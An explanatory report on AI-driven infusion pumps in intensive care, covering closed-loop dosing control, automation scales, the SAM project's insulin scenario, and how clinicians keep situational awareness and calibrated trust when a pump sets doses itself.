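# Clinicians' Situational Awareness and Trust with AI-Driven Infusion Pumps

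## What does an AI-driven infusion pump do, and what is left to the clinician?

An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid into a vein at a set rate. More than 70% of hospital patients receive an intravenous infusion, according to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026), and a patient in intensive care can be on six to twelve at once. With an ordinary pump, a person chooses the rate and the pump maintains it. An AI-driven pump also chooses the rate. It measures how the patient responds to the drug, calculates a new rate from a model that it adjusts to that patient, and changes the rate itself. A nurse or doctor remains responsible for the patient.

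Some of the work that an AI-driven infusion pump takes over also kept the clinician informed about the patient. A nurse who resets an insulin rate every hour has to know the patient's glucose, the dose and the reason for the dose. If the pump resets the rate, the nurse can get through most shifts without knowing any of these, but will need to know them urgently when something goes wrong.

The usual argument for an AI-driven infusion pump is that it would reduce human error. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) quotes an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, which cause over 700 deaths. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) adds that administration errors are five times more likely with intravenous doses than with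 other doses. It is much less certain how many of these errors such a pump would prevent, and Sujan and colleagues call the assumption that automation reduces human error "overly simplistic".

### An insulin infusion by hand

Insulin lowers blood glucose. Too little leaves it high, and too much can push it dangerously low (hypoglycaemia), so staff have to keep adjusting the dose to the patient.

Once a doctor has prescribed the infusion, the nurse checks the patient's identity, the nurse's own identity, the prescription and the contents of the syringe. Sujan and colleagues count about 70 pieces of information in these checks. The nurse then enters the programme and the infusion limits, loads the syringe and presses the start button.

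At intervals after that, the nurse looks up the current and previous glucose results and calculates how fast the glucose is changing. If it was 15 mmol/L two hours ago and is 12 now (about 216 mg/dL in American units), it is falling by 1.5 mmol/L an hour. In one common type of protocol, the nurse looks up the current glucose and the hourly change in a table, which gives a multiplier and an instruction to raise, lower or keep the infusion rate. The nurse then uses the multiplier and the present rate to find the size of the change in a second table, and adds or subtracts it. At the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New automated insulin infusion system may potentially reduce medical errors, improve care*, a second nurse double-checks the result, which is then documented before the new dose is entered into the pump by hand.

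The procedure is tedious and easy to get wrong at several steps, but it also means that two people have just looked at the patient's glucose trend. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (2021), a white paper from the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), describes the second check as an occasion for teaching and discussion, which an autonomous pump would eliminate.

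### The control loop

In engineering terms, the nurse with the lookup tables is a controller. Closed-loop control gives that role to software, which adjusts a treatment automatically using measurements of the patient's response. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022), a review of devices that give intravenous fluids, describes the parts of such a system, and the same description applies easily to insulin.

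1. A sensor measures the controlled variable, here blood glucose.
2. The controller, which is software, subtracts the target from the measurement. The difference is the error, and from it the controller calculates an infusion rate.
3. The pump delivers insulin at that rate.
4. The patient's glucose moves, partly because of the insulin and partly because of everything else going on (infection, feeding, other drugs), and the sensor measures it again.

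Controllers differ mostly in the second step. The simplest follow "if-then" rules, much like the nurse's tables. Fuzzy logic softens those rules, so that a reading can count as partly "high" and partly "normal". A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller uses the error's behaviour over time:

$$u(t) = u_0 + K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the insulin rate, $u_0$ is a starting rate, $e$ is the measured glucose minus the target, and the three $K$s are gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose the target is 8 mmol/L, the reading is 12, and the gains, invented for this example, include $K_p = 0.5$ and $K_d = 1$. The error of 4 adds 2 units of insulin an hour. If the glucose is also falling by 1.5 mmol/L an hour, the last term subtracts 1.5 units an hour, which guards against overshooting. The middle term adds up past error.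 If a worsening infection makes insulin less effective and the glucose stays above target, this term grows and raises the rate until the glucose comes down.

The designers fix the gains in that equation, so the same history of readings always produces the same rate. An adaptive controller also takes account of how the patient responded to its earlier changes. If an extra unit of insulin an hour should have lowered glucose by 1 mmol/L but lowered it by only 0.4, the controller reduces its estimate of this patient's insulin sensitivity and makes a bigger change next time. Some controllers also forecast the reading and act on the gap between the forecast and the target, so they can change the rate before the reading moves.

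A nurse can check a fixed rule against a printed protocol. An adaptive controller is harder to check because it may set one rate for a glucose of 12 on Monday and another on Tuesday, and both may be right.

### Smart pumps, advisers and closed loops

People in the field use "smart", "automated" and "AI" loosely, and the devices behind the words leave the clinician with very different jobs.

A smart pump has a drug library and dose limits. According to *Procurement, usability and adoption of 'smart' infusion pumps* (2021), a report from HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, its purpose is to prevent harmful overdoses and underdoses by checking what staff program. On the BD Alaris and CareFusion pumps in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*, a rate outside the soft limit triggers a warning that the clinician can acknowledge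 and override. A hard limit can't be overridden, so the clinician has to program a safe dose. Neither limit uses any measurement of the patient, so a smart pump will run a rate within its limits even if that rate was right six hours ago and no longer is.

Software that recommends an infusion rate calculates it from the patient's measurements, and a person then approves the rate or enters it into the pump. A closed-loop pump sets the rate without waiting for a person to do either.

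| Device | What works out the rate | What changes the rate | Does the dosing rule adapt to the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart pump | The nurse, using a protocol | The nurse | No |
| Recommending software | Software | The nurse, or the pump once the nurse agrees | In some products |
| Closed-loop pump with fixed rules | Software | The pump | No |
| AI-driven infusion pump | Software | The pump | Yes |

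Learning and acting are separate properties, so the table does not rank systems by sophistication. Advanced software may only give advice, while a simple rule can run a pump unattended. Avital and colleagues point out that the algorithms in an advisory device and an autonomous one can be virtually the same. Connecting the sensor to the pump, or removing the requirement for approval, turns the first into the second. A small engineering change can therefore transform the clinician's role, and good results from an advisory device, with a nurse reviewing every dose, do not necessarily carry over to the same algorithm running alone.

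### What was available by 2026

*Glooko Launches EndoTool IV Cloud* (Pennic, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Glooko had begun selling a cloud version of EndoTool, adaptive dosing software for intravenous insulin, in the United States. EndoTool holds a 510(k) clearance, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants to devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The software updates a mathematical model of the patient with each new glucose result, accounts for kidney function and insulin sensitivity, and recommends the next dose. Glooko sells it as clinical decision support, which places it in the second row of the table.

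The launch report, which relays company claims, also gives a severe hypoglycaemia rate of 0.0013% among patients with badly impaired kidneys. This figure is for software that advises a nurse, and it is presumably a share of glucose readings, since if it were a share of patients, even a single case would imply a group of about 77,000.

The FDA has approved a semi-automated "artificial pancreas", which people with diabetes wear in daily life to deliver insulin under the skin. Automating drug delivery is much harder for an ICU patient with sepsis who is on a dozen drugs and can't report feeling unwell.

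Avital and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2022 and found ten systems for managing fluids, ranging from designs tested only in computer simulation to commercial products with FDA approval. Some advised the clinician and others adjusted the infusion automatically (closed loop), but a clinician set the target in all ten. One of them, Acumen Assisted Fluid Management, was first designed as a completely closed-loop system. The same review mentions that developers had built closed-loop systems for sedation, pain relief and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels), but this does not establish that those systems were cleared or in routine use.

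The evidence here does not settle whether any cleared product uses machine learning to set an intravenous rate without a clinician's confirmation. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) states that no healthcare system was then operating autonomously and making informed decisions in complex environments, but that statement is three years old and may be out of date. Mamdani and colleagues' March 2026 paper still had "theoretical" in its title, but it reports an expert panel's work and is not a register of devices. The fluid review excluded systems that control only vasopressors. EndoTool is not an example, whether or not its model counts as machine learning, because it advises clinicians and does not set the rate itself. Read cautiously, the evidence suggests that adaptive dosing and automatic delivery had each reached patients separately,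 while ICU pumps that combine them remained mostly a subject for scenarios and research.

Missing data connections are another obstacle. Mamdani and colleagues report that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals had connected their pumps to their electronic health records. Without that connection, a pump cannot directly account for a steroid that a doctor prescribed that morning.

### The SAM project's imaginary pump

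The most detailed scenario comes from a project called Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM). A human factors consultancy, NHS Digital and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital carried it out, with funding from a programme that the University of York runs with the Lloyd's Register Foundation. The University of York's summary of the same title describes the project's focus as the clinical system rather than the technology itself.

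Sujan and colleagues based their six-level scale of infusion pump automation on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for vehicles, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). Today's smart pump is at level 2 because it can carry out automatic checks, such as identifying the drug and the patient. A level 5 pump starts from a clinical guideline and modifies it based on what it learns from continuously monitoring the patient.

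The same level number can mean different things in different papers. Avital and colleagues use another scale, with four levels based on who sets the goal. At level 1, control is completely manual; at level 2, a clinician sets the target; at level 3, the system sets it; and at level 4, the system also picks the therapy and decides when to start and stop. So depending on the scale, "level 2" can mean a pump that never changes a rate or one that keeps changing rates to reach a target chosen by a clinician.

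SAM's reference case is a 68-year-old patient with type 2 diabetes who has sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) following pneumonia and needs intravenous insulin. Sujan and colleagues described this patient's care at three levels of technology and used the case in 26 interviews with patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators.

At the manual level, as described above, clinicians make 70-odd checks by eye, and the nurse programs the pump and adjusts the rate by protocol.

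At the automated level, barcodes replace the manual checks. If everything matches, the pump programs itself, displays the drug's name, selects its soft and hard limits, and starts a pre-programmed protocol without final human confirmation. The system involves the nurse only when information already in the system, such as a steroid prescription or a record of insulin resistance, suggests that the protocol will probably not work.

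At the autonomous level, the system also selects the protocol that best fits the patient's record. A device in a central vein measures glucose continuously, and the pump adjusts the insulin rate in response. Within preset limits, the system adapts to the patient's needs as they emerge, in effect creating an individual protocol, and makes changes pre-emptively.

Human confirmation disappears at the automated level, before any learning is introduced. Once the pump learns, the nurse can also no longer look up what it should be doing.

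At the autonomous level, the clinician still has to load the syringe and take over if the patient's glucose stops responding to insulin. In one of the project's worked examples, a patient with sepsis needs tighter glucose control than usual, the pump fails to detect this, and a clinician has to spot the discrepancy. This is difficult because the pump has managed septic patients successfully before, and because the error is in its glucose target, so a glucose trace exactly on that target would suggest that the pump was working well.

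Sujan and colleagues describe the clinician's role as changing from user to supervisor. Training for current pumps covers functions and menus, and these pumps fail in fairly limited and well-understood ways. A clinician supervising an AI-driven pump has to know the limits of its safe operating range, understand its actions, and check that they are clinically appropriate. The team thought these demands might justify a new job, an AI nurse specialist. Their account is based on task analysis and discussion with clinicians, not on observing anyone use such a pump.

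### What the clinician needs to know

A supervisor needs what is usually called situational awareness. The American engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard account in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), which divides situational awareness into three levels. The example below applies them to the SAM patient, with illustrative numbers.

- **Perception** is picking up the relevant facts. The nurse has noticed that the glucose is 12 and falling, that insulin is running at 6 units an hour, and that the patient started a steroid this morning.
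- **Comprehension** is understanding what the facts mean together. Sepsis and steroids both blunt the effect of insulin, so the high dose reflects a resistant patient.
- **Projection** is anticipating what comes next. As the antibiotics work and the infection clears, the insulin will start to bite, and 6 units an hour will become too much.

A good display can supply nearly everything at the first level. The other two levels depend on what the nurse contributes, particularly a mental model, which is a working understanding of the patient, the treatment and the device. With a manual pump, projection means predicting how the patient will respond to the current rate, but with an autonomous pump the nurse must also predict how the pump will change that rate. For example, a nurse may expect the pump to cut the insulin as the infection clears, and needs to be right about that. Sujan and colleagues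 warn that different people may hold partial and even contradictory models of the same pump, because its behaviour may be too complex for anyone to follow.

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which they mostly measure by asking people about it. Reliance is what a person does with the automation, such as accepting its rate, checking it or overriding it. A nurse may tell an interviewer that the pump makes them uneasy and still leave it alone for four hours because the patient in the next bed is bleeding. Another may trust it completely and check it every hour because the unit's policy requires it. Researchers therefore can't tell from a trust questionnaire who would have caught a wrong dose. The aim is not as much trust as possible but calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the pump is in the situation at hand. A pump that handles routine diabetic patients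 well may deserve much less trust with a less routine patient.

A supervisor is out of the loop when they no longer know enough about what the automation is doing to step in. For example, a nurse alerted by the pump at three in the morning may see that glucose is 14 mmol/L and insulin is running at 12 units an hour, but not know how long glucose has been that high or why. Even a nurse who is excellent at managing insulin by hand may need several minutes to work out what is happening. The FDA has listed loss of situational awareness among its concerns about closed-loop devices, but clinical evidence is limited. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, cites one qualitative ICU study suggesting that higher automation might leave clinicians less able to detect and respond to errors, and found no systematic prospective evaluation of the problem in the literature it covered.

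## How do nurses and doctors keep track of a patient on infusions?

An ICU nurse who goes to change an insulin rate usually also looks at the patient, speaks to them if they are awake, and notices whether the feed has stopped or the skin around the cannula is swelling. Nurses don't plan most of these observations, but make them because they are already at the bedside. The observations help the nurse connect the dose with its effect, for example when a patient is clammy and confused an hour after the insulin rate was raised.

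If the pump changes its own rate, the nurse has one less reason to go to the bedside. ICU staff describe quite convincingly what they would lose by going less often. But the evidence for this loss comes mostly from interviews and studies of ordinary pumps, and none comes from a pump that chose its own doses.

### What staff learn from looking at the patient

Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed four nurses and three resident doctors from the ICU of a Bristol teaching hospital. All seven work with a great deal of data, and they cared more about trends than single readings. They also judged readings against what was normal for the patient. One nurse pointed out that the textbook blood pressure of 120/80 is quite abnormal for some people.

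They also wanted "end-of-bed" information, meaning what a clinician learns by standing at the bedside and looking at the patient. The readings may not show, for example, that a delirious patient needs someone constantly at hand to stay safe. Much of the discussion was about when a patient could leave intensive care, so it bears on infusions only indirectly, but it suggests that doctors value the bedside view as much as nurses do.

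Doctors get that view less often. One of the Bristol doctors described returning to the unit after time away and struggling to work out what was currently wrong with a long-stay patient. *Critical care physician cognitive task analysis*, a study of two academic ICUs, found that the critical care team relied partly on recognising patterns and partly on stories about the patient, and had to work to keep a shared understanding of the case with colleagues outside the unit. A doctor's knowledge of an infusion is therefore often second-hand. If the nurse has stopped following the insulin because the pump is handling it, a doctor who asks the nurse about it will learn less too.

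### Interviews about an imaginary pump

Sujan and colleagues interviewed 26 people between May and November 2019 about how an AI-driven pump might change this work, using the SAM project's patient with diabetes and sepsis as the example. They spoke to four patients who had been in intensive care, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators. The patients and staff all came from one English hospital with a 16-bed ICU. Each interview lasted 20 to 45 minutes, and the team then sorted the transcripts into themes.

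Of the 13 staff, four held ICU nursing posts, one was an anaesthetic trainee, and the rest were educators, pharmacists and managers. Some of the most interesting remarks in the study come from a single person, so they are better read as good descriptions of a problem than as the opinion of ICU staff in general.

One ICU nurse objected to the pump partly because "sometimes it isn't just numbers". The nurse described looking at a patient and knowing that the day would end badly before any measurement showed it. A pump that responds only to glucose cannot detect whatever the nurse saw.

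The second objection was to the claim that automation would give nurses more time. The nurse checks the pumps while assessing the patient and doesn't set aside ten minutes for them, so automatic adjustment "would probably only free up seconds". The nurse added that relatives are watching, and that changing a pump at least shows them somebody is doing something.

If a nurse adjusts one insulin infusion every hour of a 12-hour shift, and each adjustment takes ten seconds at the pump, automating the button presses would save two minutes per shift. The pump in the scenario would save much more time, because it would also take over the glucose readings and the calculation, and hospitals might drop the second nurse's check. But it would also remove the steps at which the nurse learns the patient's glucose level and has to think about it. The nurse's estimate therefore probably understates both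 the time automation would save and what would be lost.

Staff also wanted to stay in control. A nurse in this ICU often spends a whole shift with one patient and feels responsible for them, and participants thought a manual override would preserve some of that control. One nurse asked whether a coroner would accept the explanation that the pump hadn't alerted the nurse if the noradrenaline (a drug that raises blood pressure) stopped and the patient died. An override would not fully address this concern, because the nurse has to know that the rate is wrong before changing it.

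A member of the hospital's education staff worried that colleagues may become complacent, moving on to the other pumps without checking one that indicates it is working properly. Some of the developers had the opposite worry, that clinicians would not trust an unfamiliar system at all. Both could happen on the same ward, where clinicians could easily distrust a pump in its first month and stop checking it by the sixth.

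The same educator described a harder case, in which a protocol allows up to 4 ml of insulin an hour, the pump is already at 4, and the patient's glucose is still 25 after 15 minutes. The educator asked whether the pump would go to 6, then 8, then 12, and at what point it would report that something else was going on. A nurse raising the dose by hand has to answer a similar question at each increase, which gives the nurse a chance to suspect a blocked line or a worsening infection. Automatic adjustment removes these chances unless the designers replace them with something else.

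In the interviews, staff also said that colleagues' skills had declined after earlier systems arrived, and they feared that nobody could take over if the pump failed. A developer compared the nurse's new role to monitoring a nuclear power plant from its control room. Developers and regulators mostly thought existing medical device standards were a good starting point, and one participant estimated that about 80% of current practice would carry over. All four patients valued the company of nurses, and one said they would feel a bit lost with only machines, even if the machines were doing the job well.

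Sujan and colleagues argue that clinicians have their own mental model of the patient, and may feel "out of the loop" if the pump uses a different model or doesn't explain what it is doing. They suggest that continuous feedback could help clinicians build situational awareness and trust. "Out of the loop" is the researchers' phrase. The participants said only that they wanted to know what the AI was doing and wanted it to check the same things they would.

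The claim about feedback is a hypothesis. Nobody in the study had used such a pump or seen a prototype of the feedback, and the researchers did not measure anyone's awareness. People are also not very good at predicting how they will behave around a machine they have never used. The interviews are better evidence about current work, because the nurse who checks pumps during the patient assessment was describing a daily task.

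### Where infusion work departs from procedure

Procedures give a misleading picture of what an AI-driven pump would replace. In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) mapped infusion work in a 20-bed ICU in the English Midlands. Using functional resonance analysis, they broke the work into 38 functions (things that have to happen) and examined how each one varies and how that variation affects the others.

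Officially, a doctor writes a prescription and a nurse then gives the drug. In an emergency, the doctor may give the order aloud and write it up later, though two nurses should hear it if the drug is high-risk. Sometimes a nurse acts before a doctor gives any order. If a continuous infusion is about to run out and the doctors are busy elsewhere, the nurse may keep it going, expecting them to renew it.

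Nurses also have to decide what to give first. The sickest patients may be on 10 to 20 infusions with only a few lines into a vein, and some drugs cannot share a line. A nurse may run a short infusion before a more important one to get it out of the way, or run one faster than usual to make room. They may even use an access site that shows early signs of infection, because delaying an urgent drug would be worse. The order keeps changing, as when a spike in blood glucose moves insulin ahead of other drugs.

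Double-checking varies the most. Nurses sometimes skip the second check or do it after the infusion has started. They often do it together, although an independent check requires each nurse to work alone. This is partly because the rules conflict, since a nurse should not leave their own patient but also has to check a colleague's infusion. Nurses resolve the conflict by judging the risk. They insist on a more thorough check if the drug is dangerous, the colleague is new or the patient looks particularly ill, but may accept a quick confirmation if the drug is low-risk and the nurse is experienced.

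This judgement depends on situational awareness. According to Furniss and colleagues, the nurse and doctor should ideally share a coherent view of what is wrong with the patient and what is likely to happen next, so that an order that doesn't fit makes them uneasy. That unease prompts them to ask a question or check more carefully. A pump that programs itself from a matching barcode gives them less opportunity to do this, because the drug can start before anyone has had time to feel uneasy.

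The automated pump in the SAM scenario can flag a steroid only if it is in the patient's record. If a doctor has ordered the steroid aloud and nobody has recorded it yet, the nurse knows about it but the pump can't flag it. Furniss and colleagues also warn that a system that refused to give any drug without a written prescription could be disastrous in urgent cases.

The study cannot show that the workarounds are safe, because the team deliberately left ordinary errors out of the analysis and declined to judge which departures were good or bad. It also cannot show how often the workarounds happen. The material came from roughly monthly workshops over nine months and two walks through the process, and the unit's own clinicians were among the authors. But this ICU is probably not unusual. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Lyons and colleagues,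 2018) examined 16 English hospital trusts and found that policy and practice often did not match, and that some of the policies may be impractical.

### One nurse's awareness or the whole unit's

Endsley's three levels (perception, comprehension and projection) describe what one person knows. For example, *Situation awareness in intensive care unit nurses* (Ghaderi, Esmaeili and Ebadi, 2022) uses her model to analyse interviews and field observations of 27 ICU nurses in Tehran. Endsley's account also covers teams, but it treats a team's awareness as made up of what each member knows.

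In 2006, the British ergonomist Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed a different view, distributed situational awareness, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and devices and arises from the exchanges between them. The idea is close to distributed cognition, an older theory developed by Edwin Hutchins and colleagues. *Using the DiCoT framework for integrated multimodal analysis in mixed-reality training environments* explains that Hutchins extended the study of thinking from the individual mind to the people, tools and surroundings involved in it.

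*Understanding Infusion Administration in the ICU through Distributed Cognition* used observations and interviews to study how nurses handle pumps, and found that much of the thinking was spread across the unit. In *The devil is in the detail*, Furniss, Dean Franklin and Blandford (2019) observed an ICU for 37 hours, including 23 infusions, to study how staff and technology processed information together. The unit's "closed-loop documentation system" kept records but, despite its name, did not choose doses. The researchers found that it contributed to safety but also compromised it, creating new risks for staff to manage.

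Suppose the SAM patient's glucose climbs overnight. The nurse knows the feed rate went up at ten o'clock. The pharmacist knows a new antibiotic comes dissolved in dextrose, a sugar. The doctor has just ordered a steroid, and the pump has a record of every glucose reading since noon. On Endsley's account, the nurse in charge should be able to explain the rise and predict what will happen next. On the distributed account, the nurse doesn't need to know all four facts, as long as each one gets in time to whoever is setting the dose, including the pump if it is AI-driven.

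The distributed account is the better guide to designing the system. No nurse can keep every detail of 20 infusions in mind, and a pump that receives no data about the steroid will dose badly even if the nurse is alert. The distributed account also discourages hospitals from blaming one inattentive person for a failure that began with a missing connection.

Its weakness is that it can make a unit look well informed when nobody in it understands the patient. A pump can store a perfect glucose trend that nobody understands. Endsley's account is more useful when the pump stops and a nurse has to take over, because what matters then is what the nurse already understands and can find out in the next minute or two.

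### Would automation leave more attention for the patient?

One could reasonably argue that automation would instead make nurses more aware of their patients. ICU nurses are busy, and using lookup tables takes their attention away from the patient. Several of the people Sujan and colleagues interviewed expected an AI-driven pump to reduce manual work and let clinicians concentrate on other parts of care. A nurse who no longer has to calculate insulin doses could spend the time looking at the patient, talking to the family or thinking about why the patient needs so much insulin. On this view, nurses would learn about a patient's condition more efficiently by deliberately checking on the patient than by adjusting pumps.

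During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals moved infusion pumps out of patients' rooms and ran long tubing back to the bed to reduce nurses' exposure. Shah, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of Intravenous Pumps Relocation for Critically Ill Isolated COVID-19 Patients*, counted how often nurses entered the rooms at one teaching hospital. The average fell from 15.36 entries to 7.92. So pumps do seem to bring nurses to the bedside, though the drop presumably exaggerates the effect because nurses were also trying to limit their exposure.

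The number of patients with high blood glucose, low blood pressure or bacteria in the blood did not change significantly, which is weak support for the view that the visits were dispensable. However, Shah and colleagues did not measure what the nurses knew, and their outcomes would not reveal a half-hour delay in noticing a deterioration. Moving the pump removed the walk to the bed, but the nurses still chose the infusion rates. An AI-driven pump would take over that decision as well.

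Weaver, Steinheiser and colleagues (2023) interviewed staff at six hospitals in the northeastern United States about keeping infusion pumps in the corridor during the pandemic. A participant with three very sick patients found it easier to adjust rates from the corridor while checking on all of them. Colleagues could hear each other's alarms and help, and one participant said that everybody was aware of what was going on with their patients. But nurses found it harder to inspect the place where the line entered the vein, and someone walking past could press "continue" on a beeping pump without knowing that the patient's nurse had stopped it for a reason. There were only eight interviews, and conditions during the pandemic were unusual, but the accounts suggest that keeping pumps in the corridor can help staff across the unit monitor them while making it harder for nurses to observe their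 patients.

Hospitals can also replace some of the lost observations with scheduled checks. In its guidance on pumps outside the room, NursingCenter (2020) told nurses to assess the infusion site every two hours, when repositioning the patient. This works for a swollen arm because nurses know what to look for. It is harder to write an instruction for noticing that something is wrong with a patient when there is no specific sign to look for.

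To decide between the two views, researchers would have to compare nurses caring for similar patients with and without automatic dosing, and separately measure how the nurses spend their time and what they know. If automation frees attention, nurses with automatic dosing should spend more time with the patient and notice a new problem at least as quickly as the others. If awareness is a by-product of manual work, they should be slower to notice the problem and less able to explain the current dose, even if they spend just as long at the bedside. Researchers could add a third group, with automatic dosing and a scheduled review of the patient, to test whether the review restores any awareness lost with the manual work.

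Whether automatic pumps give nurses more attention for each patient may well depend on staffing. Each nurse in the Midlands ICU generally looks after one patient. If a hospital responds to automatic pumps by giving each nurse two, the freed attention will go to the second patient, and the first will lose the nurse's visits to the pump without getting any extra attention.

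## How can a clinician's picture of the patient differ from the pump's?

A nurse who has just examined a patient can still disagree with the dose the pump sets. The nurse's picture of the patient comes from the bedside, the notes, colleagues and experience. The pump uses sensor readings, its past infusion rates, a target, and an estimate of how strongly the patient responds to the drug. Any of these can be wrong or out of date, and so can the nurse's picture.

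The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists many of the ways a clinician's picture of the patient can differ from the pump's. For example, the FDA asks makers to identify where accepted practice relies on a comprehensive assessment of the patient but their device will use a single measured variable. The guidance covers ventilators and anaesthesia machines as well as infusion pumps, and it lists hazards to design against without estimating how often they occur.

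### A feed stops for a scan

An ICU patient who can't eat usually gets liquid feed through a tube, and staff may stop the feed before a scan. The nurse who stops it knows at once that the patient will need less insulin. An insulin pump has no sensor for the feed, so unless someone has connected it to the feeding pump or the patient's record, it can't respond until the patient's glucose falls.

An invented and heavily simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose glucose changes each hour by

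$$\Delta G = F - S \times u$$

where $F$ is the rise from feed and stress (in mmol/L per hour), $S$ is the fall that each unit of insulin produces, and $u$ is the insulin rate in units per hour.

Two patients could both be on 4 units an hour and steady at 8 mmol/L. In the first, $F$ is 6 and $S$ is 1.5, so the insulin removes exactly what the feed and stress add. In the second, $F$ is 2 and $S$ is 0.5, and the two effects cancel again. The second patient gets less glucose but responds much less to insulin.

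The pump's readings and doses are identical for both patients, so no software could use them to tell the patients apart. It could calculate only the ratio of $F$ to $S$, which is 4 in both cases. Telling them apart would require a change, such as a different dose. If the pump raised the insulin to 5 units, glucose would fall by 1.5 mmol/L an hour in the first patient and by only 0.5 in the second. But disturbing a stable patient to learn about them carries risk, and a nurse could find out much of the answer by checking whether the feed is running.

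If the first patient's feed is stopped, $F$ drops from 6 to 2, with the remaining 2 due to the stress of the illness. The nurse knows that about 1.3 units an hour (2 divided by 1.5) will now be enough. If the pump stays at 4 units an hour, glucose falls by 4 mmol/L an hour, from 8 to 4 in the first hour, which is on the edge of hypoglycaemia.

The pump would react before the hour was up, but its correction would come late for two reasons. According to the FDA, every sensor takes some time to register a change, and the delay can be negligible or harmful depending on the device. Insulin also acts slowly, so the patient keeps responding to the old rate after the pump has changed it. Suppose the readings lag blood glucose by 15 minutes, a new insulin rate takes 30 minutes to have any effect, and the pump finds the right rate on its first attempt. This example is simplified, because insulin wears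 off gradually and feed takes time to leave the gut, and the assumption about the first attempt favors the pump.

| Time | Glucose in the blood | Sensor reading | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 8 | 8 | The nurse stops the feed |
| 10:15 | 7 | 8 | The sensor shows no change yet |
| 10:30 | 6 | 7 | The pump cuts insulin from 4 units to 1.3 |
| 10:45 | 5 | 6 | The earlier insulin is still working |
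| 11:00 | 4 | 5 | The cut takes effect and glucose levels off |

A nurse who cut the insulin at 10:00 would have stopped the fall at 6 mmol/L, and one who planned ahead and cut it at 9:30 would have prevented it. This advantage does not depend on calculating doses better than the pump. A faster sensor would help, but even with no sensor delay, the pump would first receive a reading of 7 at 10:15, and the glucose would still reach 5.

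The pump's correction could also be the wrong size. If an adaptive controller's model still has the feed running ($F = 6$), it can account for the sudden fall in glucose only by an increase in the patient's sensitivity to insulin. It would raise its estimate of $S$ from 1.5 to 2.5 and set a rate of 2.4 units an hour. That is still too much, and glucose would keep falling by 1.6 mmol/L an hour.

Further readings would move the estimate in the same direction until the pump settled at the correct dose of 1.3 units, but with an $S$ of 4.5, three times the true figure. When the patient came back and the nurse restarted the feed, glucose would rise by 4 mmol/L an hour. The pump would calculate from its estimate that the patient needed about 0.9 extra units, but the patient would need 2.7.

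### Insulin that has not acted yet

The same slowness can make a pump give too much. The FDA describes a decision table that researchers tested by adjusting an infusion once an hour, and that a manufacturer then builds into a controller that updates more often. If the table says to add 1 unit an hour whenever glucose is above target, a nurse adds 1 unit and checks again an hour later. A controller applying the same rule every five minutes could add 12 in that hour, most of them before the first had much effect. The nurse's hourly routine gives the insulin time to work. The guidance therefore suggests that manufacturers consider limiting the total dose, including drug that the pump has delivered but the body has not yet responded to.

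Nurses can make this mistake too, especially when they take over from a pump. If the pump gave 10 units of insulin in the previous hour and has only just cut the rate to 1 unit an hour, the patient may be in a lot of danger. A nurse who sees only the current rate and a glucose of 7 may reasonably conclude that the patient is safe.

### When the pump has a different goal

A nurse's glucose target can also differ from the pump's, even when both are using the same information. Before a journey to the scanner, a nurse may be happy with a glucose of 11, because hypoglycaemia in a hospital lift is harder to treat than slightly high glucose. Unless someone changes the pump's target, it will keep bringing the glucose down to 8.

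The difference may also be about how far ahead to plan. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) showed 24 ICU clinicians an AI system that recommended fluid and vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis in four-hour periods, aiming to reduce deaths. The clinicians found four hours reasonable for a fairly stable patient, but several would not commit to a riskier treatment for that long. They preferred to give some fluid and see within an hour or two whether it worked before deciding about vasopressors. A clinician with that plan may reject a recommendation to give both treatments now, even if the system's assessment of the patient's condition matches their own.

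### Bad readings and other treatments

The autonomous pump in the SAM scenario measures glucose through a device in a central vein. If a nurse starts an antibiotic dissolved in dextrose through a neighbouring channel of the same line and some of the sugar gets into the sample, the sensor could read 14 when the patient's glucose is 7, and the pump would raise the insulin. A nurse who notices that the reading jumped when the antibiotic started will want a blood sample from another site.

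A controller may base a dose on an odd reading that a person could discount. This is presumably why the FDA warns that a sensor accurate enough for use by itself may not be accurate enough inside a closed loop. Sensors can also drift out of calibration slowly, without a sudden jump for the nurse to notice.

Sometimes a pump doesn't directly measure what it is meant to control, even when its sensor works perfectly. The guidance gives the example of automatic oxygen delivery for newborns, which aims to control oxygen in the arteries. Continuous blood tests may be impossible, so the device relies on a pulse oximeter, which estimates oxygen through the skin and can be less accurate at low oxygen levels.

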